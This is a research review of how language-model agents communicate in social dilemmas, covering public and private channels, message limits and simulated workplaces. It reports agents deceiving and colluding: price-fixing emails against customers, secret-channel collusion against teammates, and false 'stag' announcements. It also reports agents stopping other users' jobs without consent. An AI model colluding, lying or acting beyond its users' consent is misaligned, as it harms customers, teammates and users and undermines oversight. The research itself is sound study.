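Shi and colleagues found that some agents earned much less than others in groups that mixed models. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.8 points a round, while each of the others earned 2.4. With four Claude agents instead, the Llama agent earned almost nothing and each Claude agent earned 2.6. The gap lasted from the first round through the tenth. A single Claude agent among four Llama agents earned 6 points, about three times as much as each Llama agent.

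Shi and colleagues argue that Llama treats announcements as commitments while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk, but their own data make this doubtful. In the groups where Llama announced first, the payoffs are consistent with the other four agents always ordering the expensive dish and Llama ordering the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. Given the rates of broken announcements, the GPT-5.2 agents must have announced the cheap dish about 79% of the time and the Claude agents only about 14%. Llama therefore cooperated more with Claude, even though Claude promised to cooperate far less often. In all-Llama groups, Llama almost always ordered the cheap dish, although nearly every agent had announced the expensive one.

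A simpler explanation is that Llama cooperated more readily and the other models would have exploited this even without messages. Running the mixed groups without messages would help settle this. The pattern also depends on which models are in the group and how many of each, since two Llama agents grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents earned nearly 3 points more than the GPT-5.2 agents.

One agent can earn much more than others without exploiting them. In the bar game, a single Claude agent grouped with four Llama agents earned up to 8.5 points more than they did. But the Llama agents stayed home and earned almost nothing, as they also did in all-Llama groups, so Claude used a place they had left empty.

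Agents in a mixed group can understand each other's messages and still not cooperate. When one Claude agent played the diner's dilemma with four GPT-5.2 agents, nearly all of them at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but every agent earned 2 points a round, the same as when they were lying.

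## Public forums compared with private messages

In a group of three or more, an agent can address everyone or only one partner, and that choice affects who can later compare what it said with what it did. Seyedin and colleagues tested both channels in their five-player public goods game.

### Four channels in one game

Seyedin and colleagues tested six models in June 2026, when several of them were already old. Groups of five copies of one model played 20 rounds with no messages, public messages, private messages or both. No manager could punish or reward anyone. Each cell of the table gives the cooperation rate, which counts any contribution above zero as cooperation, followed by the mean contribution out of 20 tokens.

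| Model | No messages | Private | Public | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% / 10.0 | 100% / 16.6 | 100% / 20.0 | 100% / 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% / 9.95 | 100% / 10.0 | 100% / 12.4 | 100% / 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% / 9.7 | 98% / 13.5 | 100% / 15.1 | 100% / 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.5% / 5.6 | 31.5% / 3.3 | 99.5% / 15.0 | 93% / 18.5 |
| Grok 3 | 4.5% / 0.4 | 77.5% / 12.2 | 95% / 19.0 | 95% / 19.0 |
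| Qwen Plus | 0% / 0.0 | 15.5% / 1.22 | 55.5% / 5.25 | 62% / 5.68 |
| Average of the six | 59% / 5.9 | 70% / 9.5 | 92% / 14.5 | 92% / 14.7 |

The payoff formula gives an average player 20 tokens plus 0.6 for every token of the mean contribution. That comes to 23.6 tokens a round without messages, 25.7 with private messages, 28.7 with public ones and 28.8 with both, out of a possible 32. Players would earn 20 tokens if nobody contributed, so the most they could gain by cooperating was 12. They earned about 72% of that gain with public messages, 47% with private messages and 30% without messages.

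Adding a private channel to a public one barely changed contributions on average. GPT-4o contributed a little less with both channels than with public messages alone, and Gemini contributed more.

Dividing the mean contribution in the table by the cooperation rate gives the average amount agents contributed when they contributed anything. In the silent games, this was about 10 tokens, or half of what they could give, for Claude, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini. Models may simply pick half when they have nothing else to go on. With public messages, the average was 20 for Claude and Grok agents and about 15 for DeepSeek and Gemini agents, so the messages may have worked largely by giving the group a higher number to settle on.

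Grok's cooperation rate of 95% and mean contribution of 19.0 tokens would result if every agent gave 20 tokens in nineteen rounds and nothing in one. The averages don't show which round that would be. It could be the first, since Grok contributed almost nothing when its agents couldn't communicate, and they may have had no messages to read before their first choice. It could also be the last, when the agents had no later cooperation to protect.

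### Is private talk worse than silence?

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that private messages alone can be worse than no messages. In their table, this is true only of Gemini, whose cooperation rate fell from 55.5% in silence to 31.5% with private messages, which cost its agents about 1.4 tokens each per round. The other five models contributed at least as much with private messages as in silence, and Grok contributed far more.

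Gemini's fall in cooperation is smaller than the difference between two runs of the same condition. Seyedin and colleagues also ran a baseline experiment with the same six models, again in groups of five copies with no manager and no messages. In that baseline, Gemini cooperated in 96% of decisions and DeepSeek in 64%. In the no-message condition of the four-channel experiment, the figures were 55.5% and 97%. Gemini's rate therefore differed by about 40 points between the two experiments, and DeepSeek's by 33 in the opposite direction, with no change in the channel. If the baseline figure for Gemini is the right one, private messages reduced its cooperation much more than the table suggests, and public messages barely increased it.

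The paper gives no measure of how much groups varied within a condition. It advises caution about differences of a few percentage points, but that warning seems too weak when results for the same condition can differ by 40 points.

There may also have been fewer groups than the five per condition that the main text describes. Five groups of five agents over 20 rounds make 500 decisions, so every cooperation rate should be a multiple of 0.2%, but rates such as 55.5%, 31.5% and 77.5% are not. All 24 rates are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be with two groups making 200 decisions, and according to the appendix the number of trials ranged from two to five. If each rate comes from two groups, Gemini's 55.5% could combine one group that always contributed with another that contributed 11% of the time.

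The advantage of public messages over private ones is more robust than that of private messages over silence, because it doesn't depend on any single model. All six models contributed more with public messages than with private ones. If neither channel were better, the chance of all six favoring the same one would be 1 in 32. Five of the six contributed more with private messages than with none, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a fifth of the time.

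Seyedin and colleagues suggest that private messages encourage side deals and unenforceable promises, while public ones create norms. Gemini agents may have sent too few private messages for this to explain their results. Across all the experiments in the paper, Gemini agents sent about 4 private messages for every 100 opportunities, and Grok agents sent 1. At those rates, the two private-only groups would have exchanged about eight messages for Gemini and two for Grok. Agents may well have written more when they had no public channel. If they didn't, two messages can hardly explain Grok's rise from 0.4 tokens to 12.2, and merely being told about a channel must have changed its choices. Something similar seems to have happened in Chupilkin's attack game, where attacks dropped before any agent could have read a message.

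### Privacy or reach

Private messages in this game also reached fewer agents. The printed instructions for groups with both channels allow one public message a round and one private message to one agent, and the private-only groups presumably had the same limit. If all five agents write publicly, each reads four messages. If all five write privately, each reads one on average. An agent whose partners choose their recipients at random has a 32% chance of receiving nothing at all:

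chance of no message = (3/4)⁴ ≈ 0.32

The lower contributions could therefore come from secrecy or simply from a shortage of messages, and the experiment can't distinguish them.

The number of players a message reaches is especially important in this game because a deal between only two players to contribute leaves both worse off. If two agents contribute all their tokens and the other three contribute nothing, the pool of 40 grows to 64 and each player's share is 12.8. The two contributors end the round with 12.8 tokens each instead of the 20 they would have kept without the deal. Three contributors would get 19.2 each, which is still a loss, and four would get 25.6. A pact therefore benefits its members only if at least four of the five players keep it, and an agent limited to one private message a round needs three rounds to recruit three others.

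Public messages may also make promises easier to check. Ordinary players see only the total contribution when there is a manager, and possibly also when there isn't. If all five have publicly announced 15 tokens and the total is 60 instead of 75, everyone knows that somebody gave less than promised. An agent that has read only one private promise learns little from a total of 60, because it doesn't know what the other three intended to give.

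People also respond to knowing that others have heard the same thing. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), participants decided whether to attempt a risky joint venture. Some learned the payoffs privately, some through a messenger who also informed their partner, and some over a loudspeaker. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes one version, in which a baker decides whether to make hot dog buns without being sure that the butcher will make hot dogs. About 10% took the risk with only private knowledge, just under half did when a messenger had told them something about what the butcher knew, and more still did with the loudspeaker. This was a coordination problem and the message was a fact about prices, so the size of the effect may not transfer to promises in a dilemma. But the design shows how to vary how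 public a message is while giving people the same facts.

A similar experiment with agents would need four conditions:

| Condition | Who receives the text | What a recipient knows |
|---|---|---|
| One partner | One agent of the sender's choice | Only that it received the message |
| Separate copies | All four partners, with identical text | Only that it received the message |
| Public message | All four partners, with identical text | That everyone received the message |
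| Separate letters | All four partners, with different texts if the sender wishes | Only that it received the message |

Comparing a message sent to one partner with identical private copies sent to every partner would measure the effect of reaching more agents. With private copies and a public message, the same agents read the same words, so any difference in the results would come from each agent knowing that the others have read them. Letting an agent write a different private message to each partner would show what happens when it can promise them different things.

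Senders might write differently if they knew whether their messages would be public or private. To measure the effect on listeners alone, researchers could record one set of messages and deliver the same texts both as separate private copies and as public messages.

They would also need many more groups than two or five. If a group's average contribution typically varied by 5 tokens around the mean (an invented figure), detecting a difference of 3 tokens with 80% reliability would take about 44 groups per condition, though these games are short and cheap to run.

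### Public lies and private deals

The deception scores can't show whether agents lie more in private, because Seyedin and colleagues extract promises only from public messages. Groups that had only private messages therefore have no score.

Qwen, the least honest model, broke 33.5% of its promises when all messages were public and 20.3% when it also had a private channel. The paper suggests that the private channel slightly reduced Qwen's public lying. I would put little weight on this difference, because there were so few groups and Qwen's rate also ranged from 13% to 33% between different types of manager.

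The paper's evidence on private deals comes from other experiments, in which the agents elected a manager every five rounds. The manager could spend tokens to reward or punish individual players, so a candidate could privately offer a reward for a vote. Among the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from vote to reward, both sides kept their word in only 18%. The voter broke 39% of these deals and the manager broke 33%.

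Some of these failures may not have been dishonest. A voter may receive several offers but has only one vote, and a candidate who loses has no rewards to give. Private deals were unreliable, but the 18% figure doesn't establish that privacy was the cause, because nobody measured how often agents kept similar deals made in front of the group.

The deals depended heavily on the manager's salary. When the job carried no salary, only Claude and Qwen agents offered deals, at rates of 20 and 12 per 100 opportunities. With a salary of 5 tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents began offering them too, and Qwen's rate more than doubled to 26. GPT-4o agents offered none in either case. The agents had the same private channel in both cases, so the channel made deals possible, but the salary led most of the models to offer them. The four-channel experiment had no manager, so its agents had no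 votes or rewards to exchange.

### Few direct comparisons

The four-channel experiment appears to be the only one that compares silence, public messages and private messages among language-model agents in the same social dilemma. Most studies, such as Chupilkin's attack game, compare a single channel with silence. The attack game also had a three-agent version, in which a private message could have excluded one agent, but the agents in it exchanged no messages.

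*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several channels among agents with a shared goal. Each agent held part of the data for a problem, such as finding the largest number in a long list, and the group succeeded if every agent gave the right answer. Agents could broadcast to everyone, write to chosen individuals, or leave files in a shared folder. Groups ranged from two agents to a hundred.

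The best channel depended on the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best with broadcasts, succeeding in 40% of cases, compared with 32% with shared files. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded in 20% of cases with individual messages and 14% with broadcasts. Liu and colleagues suggest that writing to individuals forces an agent to work out who needs what, while broadcasting fills every agent's context with material that many don't need. No agent had a reason to lie or free-ride, so these differences come from the work of handling messages. The same work could also affect agents in a dilemma, and it might make a public forum less helpful in a group much larger than five.

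### What traders say and what they write down

A public channel helps only if agents put useful information into it, and in a market they have a reason not to. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), three agents took turns trading on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company's profits would exceed a million. Each agent privately knew one or two relevant facts, such as whether sales in one country had passed a certain level, and together these facts settled the answer. If all three had announced what they knew, the price could have moved straight to the right value, but an agent that reveals its information gives up the chance to profit from it.

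Agents could post public comments in half of the markets. In every market, each agent also wrote a private explanation of each of its trades, which only that agent could read in later rounds. The study therefore compares public speech with private notes, and includes no private messages between agents.

Allowing comments had no detectable effect on how close the final price came to the truth. The theory that Galanis tests predicts this, but only because it also predicts that trading alone will reveal all the information. In the hardest markets, trading didn't reveal it all, and the typical final price gave the right answer a probability of about 50%. That left plenty of room for comments to improve accuracy. The reported effect averages four levels of difficulty, so it could miss a benefit in the harder markets.

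The public comments averaged 40 words and the private notes 83.5. Galanis treats this gap as a sign that agents were hoarding information, but a private note explaining a trade is likely to be longer than a remark to competitors even if the agent hides nothing. A second language model provided a better measure by judging whether each comment revealed the agent's private fact, withheld it or stated the opposite. Agents concealed more in the harder markets, where the others most needed the information.

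The agents also timed their honesty badly. An agent loses nothing by revealing its information after its last trade, but the first two traders were hardly more open on their last turns than at other times. Instead, honest comments became more common in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible market lengths, even when the agents knew that their market would last nine rounds.

In a later set of markets, Galanis told the agents the results of the first set, including that comments had not affected accuracy. The gap in length between private and public text grew by about 15 words, and withholding and lying became more common. Galanis ran these markets after the others instead of assigning them at random, so this comparison is somewhat weaker than the rest. Still, it suggests that what agents say in public depends partly on what they have been told about the channel.

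### Agreements that harm outsiders

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, several agents (usually four) run vending machines at one location for a simulated year. They compete for the same customers, and each tries to maximise its own profit. They can see each other's prices and stock, but they can communicate only by email, and each email goes to one recipient.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) classified 2,583 of these emails from 20 runs with 13 models. It counted 12.6% as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude against customers. Such emails appeared in every run. The agents' instructions neither encouraged nor forbade this conduct.

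About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims, though many of these may have been mistakes. The sender could have checked each of the 137 false claims about payments against its bank records. About 21% of the misaligned emails involved collusion, or roughly 70 emails, which is fewer than 3% of all emails sent. In one, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent told a Gemini 3 Pro agent that it had been discussing prices with two other sellers, and proposed $2.50 for standard snacks and $3.00 for water. An agent could thus use private emails to build an agreement across the whole group, one recipient at a time.

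The classifier probably missed some cases. In a check of 50 emails labelled by hand, it found only four of the seven that the human reader considered misaligned. But Li and colleagues count a proposal to fix prices whether or not anyone acted on it, so the figures don't show how much customers paid. The study also had no version with a public forum or without messages to compare with, so the 12.6% can't be attributed to privacy. Competing sellers might have made the same proposals in front of each other.

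A price agreement solves a dilemma for sellers but can harm their customers. In an invented example, two sellers buy water at $1 a bottle. Eight customers would each pay up to $3 for a bottle, and two would pay up to $2. If competition holds the price at $1.50, all ten buy. The sellers make $5 in total, and the customers get bottles worth $13 more to them than they paid. If the sellers use a communication channel to agree on $2.50, only eight customers buy. The sellers make $12, but the customers' gain falls to $4. The agreement leaves the sellers $7 better off and the customers $9 worse off, yet a researcher who scored only the sellers' choices would record a rise in cooperation.

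The private pact in the public goods game has the opposite effect on outsiders. When two agents agree to contribute everything, each of them loses 7.2 tokens, and each player outside the pact gains 12.8. Agreements can help or harm outsiders, depending on the agreed action, and a channel that makes agreement easier will do so for both kinds.

The outsiders can also be members of the same team. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents in a cooperating team a secret channel alongside the public one. The team's tasks included dividing up software work and scheduling hospital patients. When the prompt did not tell the pair to collude, they gained an advantage over their teammates with slightly more than half of the 19 models tested, about what chance would produce if the secret channel had no effect. They gained an advantage with many more models when the prompt told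 them to pursue their own joint reward.

The secret channel also let the pair exchange extra messages, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from this added capacity. The public goods experiment has the same problem, except that its private channel carried less than its public one. Nakamura and colleagues did find that auditing the secret channel significantly reduced collusion, which is more direct evidence that being overheard matters.

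Making a channel public to the agents would not necessarily protect anyone else. A forum that all four vending agents can read would let them agree on prices faster, since one message could reach every seller. The forum would protect customers only if they, or someone acting for them, could also read it.

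## Message form and bandwidth limits

A channel that every agent can read may still carry only a word, a number or a few sentences at a time. Such limits save money because other models have to process every message, and they make a channel easier to monitor. How much the limits reduce cooperation depends on what the agents need to tell each other.

### One word in a stag hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2026), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested about the smallest useful channel, a single word that each agent broadcasts before choosing its move. In a four-player stag hunt that pays 10 points each for the stag and 3 for a hare, cooperation was 0% without this channel and 48.3% with it.

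An earlier version of the paper gave the second figure as 96.7%, which *Byzantine Cheap Talk* still cites. The reason for the change is unclear. The old figure matches 29 successes in 30 attempts and the new one matches 29 in 60, so the researchers may have changed how they counted, keeping the same successes but doubling the number of attempts. This is a guess, and the published figure is the one to use.

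The 48.3% cooperation rate could refer to rounds or to individual choices. If all four agents hunted the stag together in 48.3% of rounds, they averaged at least 4.8 points each, well above the 3 they could get from hares. If 48.3% is the share of individual choices, and the agents chose independently, all four would have hunted the stag together in only about 5% of rounds. They would then have earned about 2.1 points each, less than if they had always hunted hares.

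*Byzantine Cheap Talk* used the same stag hunt game and one-word channel, with four models from 2024. All four agents hunted the stag in 77% of rounds, which suggests that one word can be enough for most groups to cooperate. The study didn't test the game without communication, so its results can't show how much the word contributed to that rate.

One word can be enough here because each agent has only two options, so "stag" fully states its plan. Reading "stag" from all three others may well raise an agent's confidence above the 30% it needs, especially since nobody in this game gains by lying. Among human players, Agranov (2024), in *Communication in stag hunt games*, found that talk improved results when both players gained from the better outcome and had limited effect otherwise. This pattern held whether one player or both announced their plans.

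A one-word message leaves defection just as profitable in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, though it might help start cooperation in a repeated one. Agents that fish from a shared lake also have to agree on amounts, but they can propose an equal split in three words ("10 tons each"). They need longer messages to justify unequal shares, make a promise conditional or object when another agent has taken too much.

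### False words and missing words

In other games in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, one agent always broadcast "stag" and then hunted a hare, so the stag hunt always failed and the other agents could earn points only by hunting hares. The other agents chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the fifth. Qwen and Llama agents often kept trying for the stag and averaged 0.45 points a round, while Mixtral and DeepSeek agents usually switched to hares permanently and averaged 2.42.

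The study describes these reactions as stable traits of each model, but GPT-4o's reaction varied with group size. It switched permanently in all 27 of its games in groups of four, but in only 10 of 27 in groups of five or six.

Limiting which agents could read each other's words reduced cooperation even when no agent lied. In a ring, each agent read the words of two of the other three. In a star, a central agent read everyone's word, and the others read only the central agent's. The table shows how often all four agents hunted the stag, with and without instructions that described these limits.

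| Who reads the words | Agents told | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* concludes that cooperation failed because agents reasoned about what they couldn't see, not because information was lost. The comparison doesn't fully separate these two causes, because the instructions in the right-hand column also left out the number of players, and an agent that doesn't know there are four players can't tell that a word is missing. The change in instructions also raised success from 70% to 100% even when every agent read every word.

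The informed agents had good reason to be cautious, because each knew that every agent in the ring, including itself, was missing one word. Hiding the limit worked better in this experiment, but it relied on keeping agents ignorant, and an agent with access to logs or other tools might discover the limit.

### Numbers and slogans

*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* (2026) compares messages that announce an exact contribution with messages that state only a general intention, in a game where groups have to contribute to a project for some time before anyone gets a return. The agents ran on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B. Exact numerical commitments made cooperation substantially higher and steadier, while vague messages resembling slogans helped only a little.

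Groups of Llama agents reached the profitable stage, but Qwen agents tended to free-ride and their groups stalled. Groups that mixed different agents were more likely to escape this deadlock. External incentives could fail during the early stage, when resources were scarce.

Specific pledges can help a group reach a target in a way that general appeals can't. Suppose, for example, that a project pays each of five players 40 tokens once the group has put in 100. If each player pledges 20, they can add up the pledges and see that the total is enough. A player who then keeps the 20 tokens makes the project fail and loses the 40, so everyone has a reason to honor the pledge as long as the others do. If all five players instead write "let's all do our part," they can't tell whether the total will be 60 or 140.

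A promise is easy to check when it includes a number. A player who pledges 20 tokens and contributes 12 has clearly broken the pledge, whereas almost any contribution is consistent with a slogan.

The need to reach a threshold probably accounts for some of the benefit of exact pledges. In a public goods game without a threshold, people who could exchange only numbers did not contribute more overall, and Shi and colleagues' GPT-5.2 agents eventually kept nearly all their exact pledges while contributing almost nothing. Exact pledges help agents notice broken promises, but they won't sustain cooperation unless some agent responds to the breach, for example by objecting or cutting its own contribution.

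### How long a message needs to be

No experiment appears to have varied only the length of messages among language-model agents in a social dilemma. The existing tests use teams with a shared goal, in which no agent gains by lying or free-riding. They can show how much agents need to write to share information, but not how much they need to write to make promises credible.

In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) divided the documents for a legal decision among several agents. A coordinator questioned them one at a time and then made the decision. On 53 problems with GPT-5.5, raising the limit on each message from 32 tokens (about one sentence) to 128 (a short paragraph) increased the success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. Raising the limit to 256 tokens brought no further gain.

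Teams did much worse when they had to communicate. Across eight models and twelve collections of documents, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when each agent held one of the essential facts than when a single model held them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents also had to find those facts in the documents.

Messages from agents with nothing useful to contribute can also do harm. In one set of tax problems, some agents had documents that contained none of the essential facts, and the teams succeeded 21% of the time. Park and colleagues then deleted only those agents' messages and had the model make the final decision again. Success rose to 69%. A limit on message length wouldn't necessarily fix this, because short irrelevant messages can distract a reader too.

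The content of an agent's message can matter as much as its length. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one the company delivered. Each can correctly report a 50% chance that the order and delivery match, but combining these reports doesn't show whether they do. The agents can settle the question by naming the connectors. In a larger test of this kind, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the facts gave it in all 60.

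A number is useful when it gives other agents the information they need, as a pledged contribution does, but it can also leave out the reasons behind a judgement. If two agents share a computing budget and both rate their job's urgency as 8 out of 10, they learn very little about whose job should go first. They could decide more easily if one reported a deadline tonight and the other a deadline on Friday. Deadlines are also easier to check for exaggeration.

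Agents can make better use of short messages by asking a question first. Chu and Shen gave one agent an error code and another a manual of 16 or 64 entries, with 64 tokens for their messages. The agents answered all 100 cases correctly when the first sent the code before the second replied, but only 74 when the second had to send entries without knowing the code. A compact encoding of the whole manual removed this advantage, so the lower score was partly due to how the agents wrote the entries.

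Even a complete message can be hard to use. The compact version of a 1,024-entry manual fit into 256 tokens, but the reader got only 22 of 25 cases right. It got all 25 right when it had more room to reason.

These results suggest giving agents in a dilemma at least a short paragraph and a chance to reply, but this could change when their interests conflict. Longer messages might let an agent propose a fair division, or help it invent excuses. To test this, researchers could run the same public goods game with message limits of 8, 32 and 128 tokens, and a version in which agents can send only a number. They would have to enforce the limits in software, not just ask for brevity in the prompt.

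### Fewer links and partial talk

Reading fewer messages can help when many of them are misleading. In *TodyComm*, Fan, Tognoli and colleagues (2026) trained a program to decide which of six agents should read each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Late in the discussion, two to four of the agents began giving wrong answers with plausible arguments. With four such agents, limiting each agent to one incoming and one outgoing link raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points on three of the four sets of questions and lowered it by 1 point on the fourth. With two, the limit made almost no difference.

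The limit produced its largest gain on a general-knowledge test, where accuracy rose from 64.7% to 70.6%. A single agent working alone also scored 70.6%, so the limit seems to have undone the harm from communication without adding any benefit. Choosing whom to trust mattered more than the number of links. When every agent read every other agent and all their answers counted, accuracy was only 41%.

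Random limits can work much less well, as Huang and Xiao (2026) found in *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*. They ran more than 7,000 games of Mafia with copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. In this game, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and know each other, while the rest are citizens who know only their own role. All players vote each day to eliminate someone, and the mafia eliminates a citizen each night. The citizens share a goal, so their problem is identifying the mafia.

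Simultaneous public statements helped players identify mafia members in all nine set-ups that allowed a comparison with silence, which ranged from 8 to 46 players. Most of this benefit disappeared when players spoke in turn, because later speakers tended to copy earlier ones. One-sided votes were about equally common in both versions. These votes targeted a mafia member 2.5 times as often as chance would predict when statements were simultaneous, but little more often than chance when players took turns.

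Speaking in turn could be better for agents dividing a resource, since one can make a proposal and the others can accept it. Hearing others before speaking is more harmful to agents that need to combine separate evidence.

With 70 players, full broadcast would not fit in the agents' contexts, so each agent read a random sample of 8 or 12 statements a day. Those who read 8 identified the mafia less accurately than silent players did. Those who read 12 were not clearly more or less accurate than silent players. With 46 players, agents appeared somewhat more accurate under either limit than in silence, but neither difference was conclusive.

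One possible reason is that citizens who each read only a sample of the statements have too little information in common. At the start of a 70-player game, each agent reads 8 of the 69 other statements, so an accusation reaches only about eight players. Those eight may be persuaded while the rest vote for other reasons. The mafia members already know each other and don't need the discussion to coordinate.

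The value of a short message can also change as agents gain experience. In the first broadcast games, 91% of citizens announced that they were citizens, but only 30% of mafia members made the same claim, so a missing claim was a useful clue. The agents then wrote strategy notes for later games. Within two or three rounds of note-writing, only 21% of citizens still made the announcement, and the clue lost most of its value.

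### What broadcasting costs as groups grow

If each of N agents sends one public message a round, each agent reads N − 1 messages, and the software makes N × (N − 1) deliveries. The next table assumes that every message uses 128 tokens. GPT-5.5 gained nothing from longer messages in the legal tasks. The last column shows how many full rounds fit in a context of 200,000 tokens if it holds nothing else.

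| Agents | Messages each agent reads | Deliveries in total | Tokens each agent reads | Rounds that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 512 | 390 |
| 50 | 49 | 2,450 | 6,272 | 31 |
| 500 | 499 | 249,500 | 63,872 | 3 |

If every agent messages every other agent, going from 5 agents to 500 multiplies the number of senders by 100 but the number of deliveries by about 12,500. At 500 agents, the agents together process about 32 million tokens a round. A model may also process old messages again each time it acts, which takes more compute.

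In Huang and Xiao's 100-player game, an agent that read just 20 statements a day exceeded its 200,000-token context by day 38. They estimate that an agent that read every statement and survived to the end would need about 330,000 tokens. A model with a longer context could hold more statements. Summaries would also help, but they could leave out old promises.

Numerical pledges take up much less space. If each agent's number and pledge together take 5 tokens, 499 pledges need about 2,500 tokens instead of nearly 64,000. Ordinary software could also compare each pledge with what the agent later did and report only the mismatches. This would keep promises public and checkable in a large group, but agents would need another channel to explain themselves or negotiate exceptions.

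A central agent could collect everyone's messages and send each agent a summary, an arrangement called a star. With 500 agents, this takes 1,000 deliveries a round, compared with 249,500 when every agent messages every other, but the group then depends on the central agent. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* tested a star with a lying agent in a stag hunt. The other agents chose stag, the cooperative option, 28% of the time when the liar was at the edge and 13% when it was in the centre.

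### Numbers without an agreed meaning

Agents may also have a channel but no shared language for it. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-4o agents play the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, Snowdrift and Harmony. In some games, each agent had to communicate by sending exactly ten numbers with no predefined meaning. The researchers compared this with plain English, silence, and numbers that served no communicative purpose. They also told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish.

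When agents used ordinary decimal numbers as messages, they mostly sent the same few. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, 82% of the numbers they sent were 0 or 1. Buscemi and colleagues treat this regularity as a sign of structured signalling, but predictable messages can also carry no information. An agent that sends ten 1s whatever it plans to do tells its partner nothing about its plan. The most common numbers were often payoffs from the game, so the agents may have been repeating figures from their instructions. It would be better evidence of a code if the numbers predicted the sender's move, or if replacing them changed the receiver's.

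Communicating in plain English made two selfish agents more cooperative in the single-round prisoner's dilemma, contrary to the theory, but communicating in numbers did not. When a cooperative agent met a selfish one in the same game, messages in either English or decimal numbers reduced cooperation. In the last of ten rounds, pairs that used English generally cooperated more than pairs that used numbers.

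Arbitrary numbers were more useful in Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment than in a single-round prisoner's dilemma between two selfish players. The silent agents in the server experiment lacked only a way to tell themselves apart, which the numbers provided, but the selfish players don't have that problem.

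## Simulated workplaces where agents serve different users

In most of the games so far, each agent knows from the rules what every outcome is worth, but a workplace agent has to infer this from its user's requests and act through tools that take time. Paliskara and colleagues built 77 scenarios of this kind, in which users want different things from one shared resource but a reasonable compromise is available.

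Researchers share a computing budget in 25 of the scenarios, patients need appointments at a full clinic in 24, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip in another 25, and programmers try to get their changes into a software release in the last three. Each scenario compares a coordinator, a peer-to-peer team and a silent team, usually with at least 20 runs of each. The models were Qwen3.8-max, GPT-5.6 (sol and terra) and Claude (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), though not every scenario used all five.

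A coordinator has the advantage over a peer-to-peer team of reading every user's request in one context and making decisions that no other agent can undo. The gap in their results therefore reflects both lost information and divided control.

### A budget that runs out by default

In one scenario, four researchers have jobs waiting to run overnight. Nadia needs 40 jobs run for an executive review on Monday. Viktor wants ten run for a paper, though the later ones add less. Omar has 40 routine tests and lets his agent drop as many as necessary. Rosa has a large job that can wait until Friday. Together the jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. All of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's would fit, using 99 million.

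The jobs start automatically. If no agent intervenes, the jobs together use about 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget in just over five hours, when each is about 35% complete. No job finishes, even though no agent has done anything aggressive.

The table gives the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best achievable value, averaged over the scenarios.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
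|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Peer-to-peer team | 30% | 12% |
| Silent team | 7% | 2% |

Messages closed about 40% of the gap between the silent team and the coordinator for Opus 5, and a third of it for Sonnet 5. Silent agents could see every job on a shared dashboard, including its owner and token use, but not how much the owner needed it, which agents could share in messages.

Many agents in larger teams did nothing. In peer-to-peer teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once. In teams of sixteen, only 10% of Sonnet 5 agents (on average, fewer than two per job) and 25% of GPT-5.6-sol agents did.

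Other agents acted too freely, stopping other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a good group score in these scenarios doesn't show that agents cooperated. A Claude model judged whether the owners had consented, and nobody checked its judgements against a human's.

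Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised the Claude teams' scores by 13 to 57 percentage points. The lead helped both when it was the only agent that could change jobs and when it could only advise. When its instructions also told it to rank jobs strictly by their value relative to the resources they used, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

That last comparison favours the lead because, even in its basic instructions, the lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone. A coordinator with the lead's instructions might have done as well. API errors also removed many Sonnet 5 runs with leads, including 134 of the 160 eight-user runs in one version.

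### A clinic with shared notes

In the clinic, between 17 and 52 agents each handle one caller. The calendar is full, so an agent with an urgent patient has to move a routine appointment and find the displaced patient another time. Paliskara and colleagues count a success only if the urgent patient gets an appointment by the deadline and the displaced patient gets a new one.

In half the scenarios, the facts that make a case urgent arrive in separate calls. For example, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls to postpone a routine blood test. His daughter, calling another agent about her inhaler, mentions that he has just started an antibiotic. The two drugs can interact, so he needs the test today. The agent she called can message the one that took her father's call or write a note on his record, which every agent can read.

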